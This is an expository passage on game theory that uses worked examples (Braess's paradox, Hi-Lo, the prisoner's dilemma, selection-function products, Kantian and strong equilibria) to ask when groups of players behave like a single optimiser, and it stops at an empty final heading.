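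Before the new road opens, the counted delay on each congested road rises steadily from 0 to 20 minutes over 2,000 drivers, which adds up to 20,000 minutes per road if we treat traffic as a continuous flow. The other two roads add 45 minutes for each of the 4,000 drivers, so the total is 220,000. After it opens, the counted delay on each congested road rises from 0 to 40 minutes over 4,000 drivers, so the total falls to 160,000.

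| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per trip | 65 | 80 |
| Total minutes for all drivers | 260,000 | 320,000 |
| Function that the equilibrium minimises | 220,000 | 160,000 |
| Lowest total a planner could achieve | 260,000 | 258,750 |

Opening a road cannot raise the minimum of any function of the traffic pattern, because the old pattern is still possible, which is why both the third and fourth rows fall. A planner would send 500 drivers over the new road and split the rest evenly between the old routes. The drivers as a group minimise a function other than the time they spend driving. In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a short note on his university website, Braess writes that the result is counterintuitive rather than truly paradoxical, because an equilibrium and an optimum differ.

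The two functions are still related closely enough to limit the damage. When travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, the potential is always between half of the total travel time and all of it. Wolitzky uses this to bound the total in the equilibrium that minimises the potential:

- It is at most twice the potential at that equilibrium.
- The potential there is no higher than it is under the planner's pattern.
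- The potential under the planner's pattern is at most the planner's total.

The equilibrium total is therefore at most twice the planner's. A sharper argument lowers this bound to 4/3, and in the example the ratio is about 1.24.

With other kinds of congestion there may be no such limit. Suppose one route always takes an hour and a second takes xᵏ hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. In equilibrium everyone uses the second route and takes an hour. If k is very large, a planner could send 99% of drivers by the second route, where they would arrive almost instantly, and the other 1% by the first, for an average of about 0.01 hours.

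Tolls can give the two functions the same optimum. In the planner's pattern, 2,250 drivers use each congested road, and one more driver would delay each of them by 0.01 minutes, or 22.5 minutes in total. If the city charges a toll on each of these roads that is worth 22.5 minutes to a driver, all three routes become equivalent to 90 minutes of travel, and the planner's pattern is an equilibrium. The tolls add to each driver's payoff the externality that the potential leaves out.

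### When the players share a goal

A potential game can have an equilibrium that doesn't maximise the potential, even when all players have the same payoff function. That function is then an exact potential, and every player wants to maximise it. In Hi-Lo, which is such a game, (B, B) is an equilibrium although (A, A) gives both players a higher payoff, because reaching (A, A) from (B, B) requires both players to switch at once. An equilibrium of a potential game only has to be a profile where no player can raise the potential by switching alone.

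The mixed equilibrium gives both players less than either pure equilibrium does. If both choose A with probability p, their expected payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)², or 3p² − 2p + 1. This is 1 when p is 0, 2 when p is 1, and lowest at p = ⅓, the mixed equilibrium. Neither player can improve on it alone, but both would do better if they both raised p or both lowered it.

Slade (1994) proves that equilibria that are not maxima of the function are generically unstable. The mixed equilibrium in Hi-Lo is one of these. If both players choose A slightly more often than a third of the time, each prefers to choose it even more often. However, (B, B) is stable against small mistakes, because B is still the better reply when each player occasionally chooses A. It is a local maximum of the shared payoff, but not the highest one.

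Economists and control engineers study this kind of problem as team theory. A team is a group whose members share one payoff function but may know different things. Their choices are person-by-person optimal if no member could improve the result alone, which is the same as being a Nash equilibrium of the team's game. In 1962 Roy Radner proved that a class of teams with smooth, strictly concave payoffs have only one person-by-person optimal solution, and that it is the best possible. A function is concave if its value at any average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points, so its graph has no dips or separate peaks.

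At an equilibrium, a small change by one member cannot improve the payoff. If the payoff is smooth, the effect of several small changes at once is approximately the sum of their separate effects, so no small joint change can improve it at a constant rate either. If the payoff is also concave, moving a little way towards any better profile would improve the payoff at a constant rate. No small change can do that, so no better profile exists.

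The payoff has to be concave in all the members' choices together. In Hi-Lo with mixing, the payoff is linear in each player's probability when the other's stays fixed, but it dips in the middle when both probabilities change together. Concavity is also not enough without smoothness. Suppose two people each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and both receive twice the lower effort minus the average effort. This function is concave but has a kink where the efforts are equal. If both choose 0, neither gains by working harder alone, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0, although both would get 1 at (1, 1).

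Radner's theorem also covers team members with different information. For example, two engineers run power stations on the same grid. Demand is either 6 units above the forecast or 6 below, with equal probability, and only engineer 1 finds out which. Each can adjust their own station's output. The team's loss is the square of each adjustment plus the square of the remaining gap between supply and demand.

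Engineer 1 now chooses a rule that gives an adjustment for each possible level of demand. In the only equilibrium, engineer 1 covers 3 of the 6 units and engineer 2 changes nothing, at a cost of 9 + 9 = 18. If both had known the demand, they could have covered 2 units each at a cost of 12. The extra cost of 6 is due entirely to engineer 2's lack of information. One person designing both rules could not do better, given what each engineer knows.

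Within this class of games, two maximisers do combine into a maximiser, and the pair ranks outcomes by their shared payoff in every game. The Cournot example falls outside this class. Its potential is smooth and concave, so the only equilibrium is the potential's maximum, but the firms earn a total of 32 there instead of 36 because the potential differs from their joint profit.

### When the players' goals conflict

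In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in matching pennies. A zero-sum game has an exact potential only if its payoffs are the sum of a part that depends only on player 1's option and a part that depends only on player 2's. Each player can then choose without considering the other. For other zero-sum games, we need another way to describe what the equilibrium optimises.

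The table shows player 1's payoffs in one such game. Player 2's payoffs are the negatives of these, so player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be low.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 1 |

The only equilibrium is (Top, Right), which pays player 1 a 2. Switching to Bottom would give player 1 only 1, and switching to Left would raise the number to 3, which is worse for player 2. Such a profile is called a saddle point, because the payoff is highest there in one direction and lowest in the other, like the middle of a saddle. In symbols, (x*, y*) is a saddle point of player 1's payoff u when

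u(x, y*) ≤ u(x*, y*) ≤ u(x*, y)

for all options x and y.

Each player is optimising against the worst case. Top guarantees player 1 at least 2, whereas Bottom guarantees only 1. Right ensures that player 2 never loses more than 2, whereas Left could mean losing 4. But (Top, Right) maximises neither player's payoff. Player 1 does best at (Bottom, Left), gaining 4, and player 2 does best at (Bottom, Right), losing only 1. The total payoff doesn't single out the equilibrium either, because it is zero at every profile.

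Matching pennies has no saddle point in pure strategies, because each player can lose 1 whichever side they show. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a saddle point in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by showing heads with probability 1/2.

### The total gain from deviating

One could argue that equilibria are always optimal by using a function that can be defined for every game. Its value at a given strategy profile is the sum of the most that each player could gain by switching strategy alone. *Finding Nash equilibria by minimizing approximate exploitability with learned best responses* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) calls this sum "exploitability". It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, so every equilibrium minimises it.

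The table gives its value for pure profiles in the three small games, with each player's options in their usual order.

| Game | Both choose their first option | Only player 2 chooses the second | Only player 1 chooses the second | Both choose their second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hi-Lo | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In matching pennies with only pure strategies, a profile can minimise the function without being an equilibrium. All four profiles have the lowest value, but that value is 2, and an equilibrium requires zero. If the players can use mixed strategies, the lowest value in a finite game is always zero, by Nash's theorem.

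Martin and Sandholm look for equilibria by adjusting a profile to reduce its exploitability. This is difficult because measuring exploitability requires knowing every player's best response. One of their two methods trains a function to predict the best responses while it improves the profile, and the other keeps a collection of candidate responses for each player. Both did better than earlier methods in their experiments on games with continuous options. A program like this meets the definition of an optimiser as a search against an objective.

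Players can have an equilibrium that minimises exploitability without minimising it themselves. Martin and Sandholm discuss a game in which player 1 chooses x and wants the product xy to be high, while player 2 chooses y and wants it to be low. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If each player keeps adjusting its own number in the direction that helps it, the two numbers move in a circle around the equilibrium. If x and y must lie between −1 and 1, exploitability is |x| + |y|, which rises and falls as the players go round and never settles at zero. The program has the same equilibrium as the players, but unlike them it works by reducing exploitability.

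The deeper problem with the reply is that it applies to every game. Exploitability measures how far a profile is from meeting the definition of equilibrium, so it is zero whenever the profile meets it. A similar function exists even for players who choose badly. If both players want the lowest payoff they can get, the function is the total amount by which each could lower its own payoff by switching. It is zero exactly at the profiles they accept, which in the prisoner's dilemma means (C, C). For two players who always choose the option printed on a card, the function is the number of players not following their card. Any pair of players has such a function, so if having one made a pair an optimiser, every pair would be one.

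By contrast, only some games have a potential. We can test for one using the payoffs alone, without knowing where the equilibria are, and matching pennies fails the test. When a potential exists, it also gives us more information than exploitability does. In Hi-Lo, exploitability is zero at both (A, A) and (B, B), but the potential is higher at (A, A). In the traffic example, we can use the potential to bound how much time the drivers waste.

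In zero-sum games, exploitability does have an independent meaning. It equals the most that player 1 could get against player 2's current option, minus the least that player 1's current option could yield. At (Top, Left) in the game above, this is 4 − 2 = 2. Each number depends on only one player's option and describes that player's worst case. Minimising exploitability is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the two players' guarantees, and each player can do its part without knowing what the other will choose.

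This fails when the players' interests are not opposed. In Hi-Lo, both A and B guarantee a player only 0, so all four profiles have the same sum of guarantees, including (A, B), which is not an equilibrium. The gain from switching away from A depends on what the other player does, so no score based only on a player's own option can pick out the equilibria.

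## Players who move in turn

Two players who choose at the same time may have no equilibrium, or several with no way to settle on one. The situation is different if player 1 moves first and player 2 sees that move before replying, as in chess, or in a sale where the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses.

### Backward induction

We can work out what such players will do by starting with the last move. The last player faces a one-person problem, because every earlier move is already fixed, and we solve that problem for each way the game could have gone so far. The player before can then predict the reply to each of its own moves, so it faces a one-person problem too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first move. Game theorists call this backward induction. Hedges traces it to Ernst Zermelo's early work on chess. Escardó and Oliva, in *Computing Nash Equilibria of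 Unbounded Games*, credit von Neumann and Morgenstern instead, because Zermelo asked which positions White could win from, not how a player should choose each move.

In the worked example, Jeremy and Marie share two identical cakes. Jeremy cuts the first cake in two, and Marie decides which of them picks a piece first. Jeremy then cuts the second cake, and whoever picked second last time picks first. Each wants as much cake as possible.

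- **Jeremy's second cut.** If he has the first pick, he cuts off a sliver and keeps almost the whole cake. If Marie has it, he cuts the cake in half.
- **Marie's decision.** Let f be the size of the smaller piece of the first cake. Picking first gives her 1 − f now and nothing later. Waiting gives her f now and ½ later. Picking first is better if f is below ¼, and waiting is better if f is above ¼.
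- **Jeremy's first cut.** He ends up with 1 + f if f is below ¼ and 1½ − f if it is above, so he makes the smaller piece exactly ¼.

Jeremy gets 1¼ cakes and Marie gets ¾.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

When players move in turn, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every situation in which the player might have to choose, including situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium of such plans can depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. The game below has the same payoffs as an example in Bolt (2019), *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory*.

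| Player 1's move | Player 2's reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Accept | 1, 0 |
| Up | Punish | −1, −1 |
| Down | Keep | 0, 1 |
| Down | Give | 1, 0 |

Suppose player 2 plans to punish Up and to keep after Down. Player 1 then does best with Down, which gives it 0 instead of −1. Player 2 gets 1, the most it can get in this game, so neither player gains by changing plans, and these plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 went Up anyway, player 2 would accept, because accepting would give it 0 and punishing would give it −1.

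A subgame is what remains of a game after some opening moves. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not the players ever reach it. In this game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 2 accepts after Up and keeps after Down, so player 1 goes Up. Bolt notes that we can check for subgame perfection one decision at a time, by asking whether anyone could gain from changing a single move at any point in the game.

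### The product of selection functions

Escardó and Oliva turned backward induction into an operation that combines selection functions. In its basic form, each player's selection function returns exactly one option, so a maximiser needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Let ε be player 1's selection function and δ player 2's, and let q(x, y) be the outcome when player 1 plays x and player 2 replies y. The product finds player 2's reply to each first move, and then player 1's choice given those replies:

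1. For each x, let f(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)).
2. Let a = ε(x ↦ q(x, f(x))).
3. Return the pair (a, f(a)).

In symbols, (ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, f(a)). The function f is player 2's whole strategy, and the pair (a, f(a)) is the play, meaning the moves the players actually make.

In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, Escardó and Oliva describe a driver who chooses a petrol station. The owner of the stations then chooses which fuel the driver must buy. The driver wants the lowest price and the owner wants the highest. Suppose the prices in pence are as follows.

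| | Fuel 1 | Fuel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Station 1** | 150 | 190 |
| **Station 2** | 180 | 160 |

The owner would reply to Station 1 with Fuel 2, at 190, and to Station 2 with Fuel 1, at 180. The driver therefore chooses between 190 and 180, and goes to Station 2. The product returns (Station 2, Fuel 1).

If the driver and the owner chose simultaneously, this game would have no pure equilibrium. At (Station 2, Fuel 1), for example, the driver would prefer Station 1, where Fuel 1 costs 150. When the owner moves second, the driver can't get that price by going to Station 1, because the owner would switch to Fuel 2.

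The product takes any two-move game and returns one pair of moves, so it is a single-valued selection function whose options are pairs. It therefore fits Garrabrant's type signature of agency, unlike two players who choose simultaneously. For a longer game, we can combine the last two players into one, then combine that one with the player before them, and so on.

Escardó and Oliva prove that for any fixed number of rounds the product returns the play of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players don't have to be maximisers. When they aren't, equilibrium means that every move is the one the mover's selection function would return, given what will happen later. Bolt adds that there is exactly one such equilibrium when every selection function is single-valued, because the last player's strategy is then fixed, which fixes the previous player's strategy, and so on.

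### Games without a last round

Backward induction seems to need a last move to start from. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, quote a standard textbook's claim that it cannot determine the subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite game. Escardó and Oliva showed that the product nevertheless extends to some games of this kind. Their paper on unbounded games covers those that always end, but after a number of moves that cannot be known in advance. The result also holds for games that go on forever, if the outcome is continuous.

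Roughly, an outcome is continuous if it can be worked out to any given precision from a finite number of opening moves. A total payoff in which each round counts a quarter as much as the one before is continuous, since later rounds hardly affect it. If the players win when nobody ever says "stop", the outcome is not continuous, because no finite number of silent rounds is enough to tell whether they have won. When the outcome is continuous, a program can compute the opening moves of an equilibrium play one at a time, without first reaching an end.

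In *Higher-order games with dependent types*, Escardó and Oliva (2023) describe the tree of possible moves explicitly and write their proofs in Agda, a programming language that checks each step.

### Comparison with simultaneous play

The table shows what two maximisers do in the three small games when they move at once and when player 1 moves first.

| Game | Simultaneous equilibria | Play when player 1 moves first |
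|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| Hi-Lo | (A, A) and (B, B) | (A, A) |
| Matching pennies | None | (H, T) or (T, H) |

In matching pennies, player 2 sees player 1's coin and always wins, so player 1 is indifferent and its tie-breaking rule decides which play occurs. If player 2 moved first, player 1 would always win. The product therefore depends on the order of the players, unlike the Nash sum.

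In Hi-Lo, moving in turn removes the bad equilibrium. Player 2 will match whatever player 1 picks, so player 1 picks A. Players who move in turn reach the highest payoff in any game where they have the same payoff function, because player 2 chooses the best reply to each first move and player 1 chooses the first move whose best reply gives the highest payoff. Two maximisers with a shared goal therefore always combine into one maximiser if they take turns, but not always if they choose simultaneously.

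The product also depends on payoffs that the Nash sum leaves out. If mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma paid each player a million, two players who chose simultaneously could still settle on (D, D). If they moved in turn, player 2 would reply to C with C, so player 1 would cooperate and the only play would be (C, C).

With the usual payoffs, however, both players still defect when they take turns. Player 2 defects whatever player 1 does, so player 1 defects too. If the payoffs at (C, D) and (D, C) are swapped, player 2 cooperates whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cooperates too. A pair that moves in turn always settles on an outcome, but, as with simultaneous play, no single ranking of payoff pairs therefore explains its choices across games.

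### When the second player is indifferent

A tie-breaking rule gives the product a single answer, but it can hide other equilibria. The product can keep them if each selection function returns a set, as argmax does. A first move may then have several acceptable replies with different outcomes, but player 1 needs a single outcome for each move to compare the moves. The product therefore merges the outcomes. It can use any operation unaffected by order, grouping or repetition, such as taking the highest or lowest. If player 1 accepts a move x based on the merged outcomes, the product returns x paired with every acceptable reply to it.

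Suppose player 1 chooses L or R. R ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 1. After L, player 2 chooses between a, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and b, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Player 2 gets the same payoff from a as from b.

This game has two subgame-perfect plays. If player 2's strategy is to reply with a, player 1 chooses L and the play is (L, a). If player 2's strategy is to reply with b, player 1 expects this and chooses R, so the play (L, b) is not subgame-perfect.

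| Merging rule | Merged value of L | Plays the product returns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 2 | (L, a) and (L, b) |
| Lowest payoff | 0 | R |

Taking the highest payoff wrongly includes (L, b) and omits R, while taking the lowest omits (L, a). No other merging rule would help, because the product includes L either with both replies or not at all, but the correct answer includes L with only one of them.

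Bolt and colleagues proved in general that the product returns exactly the subgame-perfect plays, for every second player and every game, only if player 1's selection function is constant. A constant player accepts the same options whatever they lead to, like the card with "cooperate" printed on it.

The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose each option leads to success or failure, and several possible outcomes merge into a success if at least one is a success. Player 1 always accepts its first option, and also accepts its second whenever the first would succeed. This player is not constant, since its choices depend on the first option's outcome. Yet the product returns the right plays for every second player and every game. The second option is acceptable exactly when some acceptable reply to the first option leads to success, and the reply to the second option makes no difference.

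The gap is in a step of the proof that changes the outcome of one move but assumes that player 1 responds as if the outcomes of all its moves had changed. The example with L and R still proves a weaker version. Suppose a player would accept an option if it led to one outcome and reject it if it led to another, with everything else unchanged. If an indifferent second player decides between those two outcomes, the product fails in the same way. So the product can be right in every game only if player 1's acceptance of an option never depends on what that option leads to. No maximiser with a real choice meets this condition, so even after the correction, the product fails in some games for ordinary players.

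The product can still be right in particular games. If player 2 is never indifferent, each first move has only one best reply, so there is nothing to merge. In a zero-sum game, two replies that are equally good for player 2 are also equally good for player 1, so merging them loses nothing. The cake game is similar because the total amount of cake is fixed. When the smaller piece is ¼, Marie gets ¾ and Jeremy gets 1¼, whether or not Marie picks first.

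### What the product computes instead

For some players, the set-valued product has a clear meaning, although it is weaker than subgame perfection. Bolt and colleagues call a play rational if player 2's reply is acceptable to player 2, and player 1's move is acceptable to player 1 under some guess about how player 2 would reply to each move. The guess may include only replies that player 2 would find acceptable, but it need not be correct.

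In the game with L and R, all three plays are rational. Player 1 might choose L hoping for a but get b, or choose R for fear of b. Every subgame-perfect play is rational, since player 1's guess is then correct.

The product returns exactly the rational plays if player 1's selection function meets two conditions:

- If player 1 accepts a move when it sees only the merged outcomes, there is some particular guess under which it would also accept the move.
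- If player 1 accepts a move under some guess, it also accepts the move when it sees only the merged outcomes.

Bolt and colleagues call functions that meet the first condition "witnessing" and those that meet the second "upwards closed". A maximiser that merges outcomes by taking the highest payoff meets only the first condition. It would choose R if it expected b, but it rejects R once it merges the outcomes of L into a single payoff of 2.

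A more cautious player meets both conditions. This player keeps all the possible payoffs from a move instead of reducing them to one number, and rejects a move only if its highest possible payoff is less than the lowest possible payoff of some other move. L could yield 0 or 2, and R yields 1, so the player accepts both. If R yielded 3, the player would reject L.

In a longer game, the product of such players first removes any last move that gives the last player less than another would. Then, working back to the start, it removes any earlier move whose best remaining result is worse for the mover than the worst remaining result of another move. This adapts a standard method, iterated removal of strictly dominated strategies, to players who move in turn. The method assumes much less about the players than equilibrium does, because they only have to avoid moves that are certainly worse than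 others and need not predict one another correctly.

Another of Bolt's examples shows that the first of the two conditions is not closed under combination. Two cautious players each choose 0 or 1 in turn. If both choose 0, chance decides between payoffs of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the players do not know how likely each is. Otherwise both get 0. Player 1 accepts 0 in the hope of the first result, and player 2 replies with 0 in the hope of the second. The pair therefore accepts (0, 0), although no single guess about the result would make both choices acceptable. The second condition, by contrast, is closed under combination.

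Bolt attributes the trouble with subgame-perfect plays to the merging step, which discards detail about the game. Bolt leaves open whether another way of representing several possible choices would keep enough of that detail. Oliva (2025) gave a workshop talk on the subject, *Non-deterministic and Stochastic Selection Functions*, based on joint work with Escardó.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

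Hedges's program for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma uses the Nash sum to turn each round into a single decision-maker's move, and the product to link the rounds. The program stops with an error if any round has no equilibrium, but this never happened in the prisoner's dilemma.

A player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all the rounds, with the payoff from round i divided by 4ⁱ. The payoff from each round is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the payoffs are the digits of the total written in base 4, and the program can represent the total without doing any arithmetic. In the main experiment, Hedges had the program compare only the first four digits and ignore differences smaller than 1/64. The experiment took about five minutes on a laptop.

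The program cannot list the infinitely many plays, so it represents them by a search procedure that takes a yes-or-no test and finds a play that passes, if there is one. When Hedges asked for any play at all, the program returned one that began with three rounds of (D, D) followed by three of (C, C). A search for a play that departed from (D, D) in the first three rounds found none, but from the fourth round onwards any moves were possible.

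The limited precision explains the change. Defecting in round i raises a player's total by 1/4ⁱ if later play stays the same. In the third round this is 1/64, just large enough for the program to detect. In the fourth it is 1/256, so the program treats cooperating and defecting as equally good. With three digits instead of four, the program required (D, D) only in the first two rounds. Hedges expected that as precision kept increasing, only the play with (D, D) in every round would remain, but with more digits the program would have been too slow to test this.

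Hedges regarded this as a shortcoming, because cooperation can be an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players punish defection. In the grim trigger strategy, for example, a player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Hedges wrote that the program misses these equilibria, and left the reason as an open problem. One conjecture was that backward induction finds only the limit of what happens in finite games, where the players always defect.

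However, the game that Hedges used has no cooperative equilibria to miss. Defecting always gains a player 1 in the current round. Punishment can cost the player at most 2 in each later round, because no round pays more than 3 and the player can always secure at least 1 by defecting. Since each round counts for a quarter as much as the one before, the total cost of punishment is at most

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

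This is less than the gain of 1, so no threat can make cooperation worthwhile. The only subgame-perfect play is (D, D) in every round, which the program found to within its precision.

Permanent mutual cooperation requires more patience. A player who defects gains 1 at once and then loses 1 in every later round, because the payoff falls from 2 to 1. The threat of that loss deters defection only if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. Testing the conjecture would therefore require a discount of at least one half, and the payoffs could then no longer be used directly as digits. Hedges tried only a discount of one quarter, at which always defecting is the right answer whether or not the conjecture is true.

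## What changes when players do not deviate alone

When players choose simultaneously, Nash's definition assumes that a player who considers switching takes everyone else's option as fixed. But a player might expect the other to make the same choice, or might plan for both to switch together. Nash's assumption enters the formula for the Nash sum in one place, so we can replace it there and see what the pair does.

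### Deviation maps

A deviation map takes the current profile and another option for one player, and returns the profile that this player compares with the current one. For Nash equilibrium, player 1's map is

U₁(a, b)(a′) = (a′, b),

and player 2's map returns (a, b′) in the same way. In a game k, player 1's decision problem is therefore a′ ↦ k(U₁(a, b)(a′)).

In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, Nardo treats the map as a free parameter. If the players use other maps, D₁ and D₂, the pair accepts (a, b) when

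a ∈ ε(a′ ↦ k(D₁(a, b)(a′))) and b ∈ δ(b′ ↦ k(D₂(a, b)(b′))).

Nardo labels this extension speculative. It does not affect the claim that the pair is an optimiser in the broad sense, since the new rule still takes any game and returns a set of profiles. But it can affect whether that set always contains a profile, and whether the pair maximises anything.

### Players whose choices match

If the players in a prisoner's dilemma are exact replicas who always choose alike, two theories of rational choice disagree about what each should do. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an option by what choosing it would cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an option by how good an outcome it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that option. The theories disagree when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause.

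A replica's choice does not cause the other replica's choice, so a causal theorist uses Nash's map. With the other's move held fixed, defecting always pays more, so both replicas defect. For an evidential theorist, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the other replica cooperates too. Player 1's map is then

D₁(a, b)(a′) = (a′, a′),

so player 1 compares (C, C), which pays 2, with (D, D), which pays 1. Player 2 makes the same comparison, and the pair accepts only (C, C).

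Cooperating can have the higher evidential value even when the match is imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, the evidential value of cooperating is 2p and that of defecting is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above ¾. A causal theorist instead uses the same probability q that the other player cooperates for both options. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 2q + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

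Causal theorists reply that the evidential argument confuses correlation with causation. As Gold and Colman (2018) put it in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, if my defecting is a sign that you will defect, it is bad news for me, but cooperating would not change what you do. They report that most decision theorists side with the causal view. An evidential theorist can answer that replicas who reason evidentially get 2 each, while replicas who reason causally get only 1. Causal theorists accept this but say that the evidential replicas were lucky to face a cooperator, and that either could have got 3 by defecting.

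The evidential map also needs a correction to describe replicas. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Each player compares (A, A) with (B, B), finds them equally good, and accepts both A and B. The pair's rule therefore accepts all four profiles, including (A, B), which replicas can never reach. Nardo removes such profiles in an example with two players who almost never choose differently, but then applies the correction inconsistently.

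In that example, player 1 is an evidential satisficer anchored at C, and player 2 is a causal maximiser. Player 1 accepts an option only if both players choosing it would give player 1 at least 2, so it accepts only C. Player 2 accepts only D. Nardo gives (C, D) as the answer, but a commenter objected that the correction removes this profile because the players choose different options. The commenter is right, and the pair accepts nothing, because no profile satisfies both players' rules and the assumption that they choose alike.

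### Asking what everyone should do

The economist John Roemer uses the same deviation map for a different reason. In his *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2019), each player asks which option it would like everyone to choose. Roemer names this approach after Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. The players need not believe that their choices are correlated, but they must trust each other. Roemer accepts that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution when people meet only once and have no grounds for trust.

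In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone chooses the same option, and no player would prefer that everyone chose a different one. In a symmetric two-player game, swapping the players' options also swaps their payoffs, so both players get the same payoff, u(a, a), when they both choose a. They therefore agree about which shared option is best, and in equilibrium the pair maximises u(a, a).

In every symmetric game, a pair that deviates together ranks the outcomes where both players choose the same option by the payoff they share. It chooses (2, 2) over (1, 1) in the prisoner's dilemma, and still does when the payoffs of the lone cooperator and the lone defector are swapped. Players who deviate alone end up at (1, 1) in the prisoner's dilemma but at (2, 2) after the swap.

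A maximum of u(a, a) might be worse for both players than a profile in which they choose different options. Suppose a phone call drops, and each person gets 1 if exactly one of them calls back and 0 otherwise. If each calls back with probability ½, each expects ½, which is the most they can get by following the same rule independently. Both would get 1 if they could agree on who should call.

Roemer proves that every simple Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other profile makes one player better off without making another worse off. The options in such a game are numbers, such as hours of work, and either every player always gains when someone else chooses a higher number, or every player always loses.

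To see why, suppose that in a game where a higher number hurts the others, some profile made someone better off than in the Kantian equilibrium and nobody worse off. If the numbers in that profile differ, the player with the lowest number would do even better if everyone else came down to it. That player would then prefer everyone choosing that number to the Kantian equilibrium, which contradicts the equilibrium's definition. If the numbers are all the same, whoever is better off gives the same contradiction. When a higher number helps the others, the proof uses the player with the highest number.

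For example, in the Kantian equilibrium of the two Cournot firms from earlier, each firm produces 3, the output that maximises their joint profit. This is efficient only for the firms, since the buyers lose more than the firms gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains when the other is more likely to cooperate. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + p, so the Kantian equilibrium is full cooperation. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, each would expect 1 + 3p − 2p², which is highest when p is ¾. Each would then expect 2.125, slightly more than the 2 from certain cooperation. They could expect 2.5 each by tossing a coin to decide who defects, but this requires a shared signal, and the theorem covers only what they can achieve by randomising separately.

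### When the players differ

Players with different payoffs usually disagree about what everyone should do. Suppose two people fish in the same lake for E₁ and E₂ hours, and each catches 12 − E₁ − E₂ fish an hour. Each fisher's payoff is their total catch minus a penalty for tiredness, equivalent to E₁²/2 fish for the first and E₂² fish for the second. If both fish for the same number of hours, the first prefers 2.4 and the second prefers 2, so there is no simple Kantian equilibrium.

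The earlier paper *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010) uses a definition that allows players to contribute different amounts. Under this definition, a profile is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone's contribution to change by the same percentage. If the first fisher works 3 hours and the second 1.5, multiplying both times by r gives them payoffs of 36r − 18r² and 18r − 9r². Both payoffs are highest when r is 1, so neither fisher wants such a change.

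| | Hours | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3.27 and 2.18 | 16.1 and 9.5 |
| Kantian equilibrium | 3 and 1.5 | 18 and 9 |

The Kantian equilibrium gives the highest possible total, 27, but the second fisher is worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. Grillo (2026) considers this an important limitation of earlier work on asymmetric games. Grillo instead treats options as alike when they give every player an equal gain over the Nash equilibrium, so that everyone benefits.

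The percentage version also depends on how the players measure their options. Suppose each fisher travels for an hour and counts this as part of the working day, so the days last 4 hours and 2.5 hours. The catch and the effort of fishing are the same as before, but now the first fisher would like everyone to shorten their day by a small percentage, and the second would like everyone to lengthen it. *Strategy Rescaling and the Stability of Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows that the choice of scale matters in symmetric games too. Nash equilibrium does not depend on the scale, because measuring an option differently does not change which option is best.

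### Switching together

Another approach, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, lets groups of players switch strategies together. A strong equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no group can switch in a way that benefits every member. A group can have one member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. A group can also include every player, so no other outcome is better for all the players than a strong equilibrium.

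In Hi-Lo, (B, B) is not a strong equilibrium, because both players gain by moving to A together. No group can improve on (A, A), so it is the only strong equilibrium.

The prisoner's dilemma has none, because the two players would leave its only Nash equilibrium, (D, D), by switching to (C, C) together.

The pair therefore never chooses (1, 1) when (2, 2) is available, but it is still not a preference maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma it accepts no outcome. If the payoffs of (C, D) and (D, C) are swapped, it accepts (C, C), even though the game still offers the same four pairs of payoffs.

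One could object that the joint switch from (D, D) to (C, C) should not count, because each player would then want to defect again. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only joint switches that would themselves last. Moreno and Wooders (1996) study a version of this idea in which players can correlate their choices. They show that a profile is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after repeatedly removing options that are always strictly worse than another. In the prisoner's dilemma that profile is (D, D), so the game has an equilibrium again, but an inefficient one.

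Unlike the Nash sum, strong equilibrium does not let us build up a group one player at a time. Suppose players 1 and 3 play Hi-Lo, while player 2 has only one option and always gets 0. If we combine players 1 and 2 first and then add player 3, we check each player, the pair of players 1 and 2, and the whole group. (B, B) passes every check, because no player gains by switching alone and both groups include player 2, who never gains. If we combine players 1 and 3 first, (B, B) fails. The definition requires us to check every possible group, not just those formed along the way.

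### Reasoning as a team

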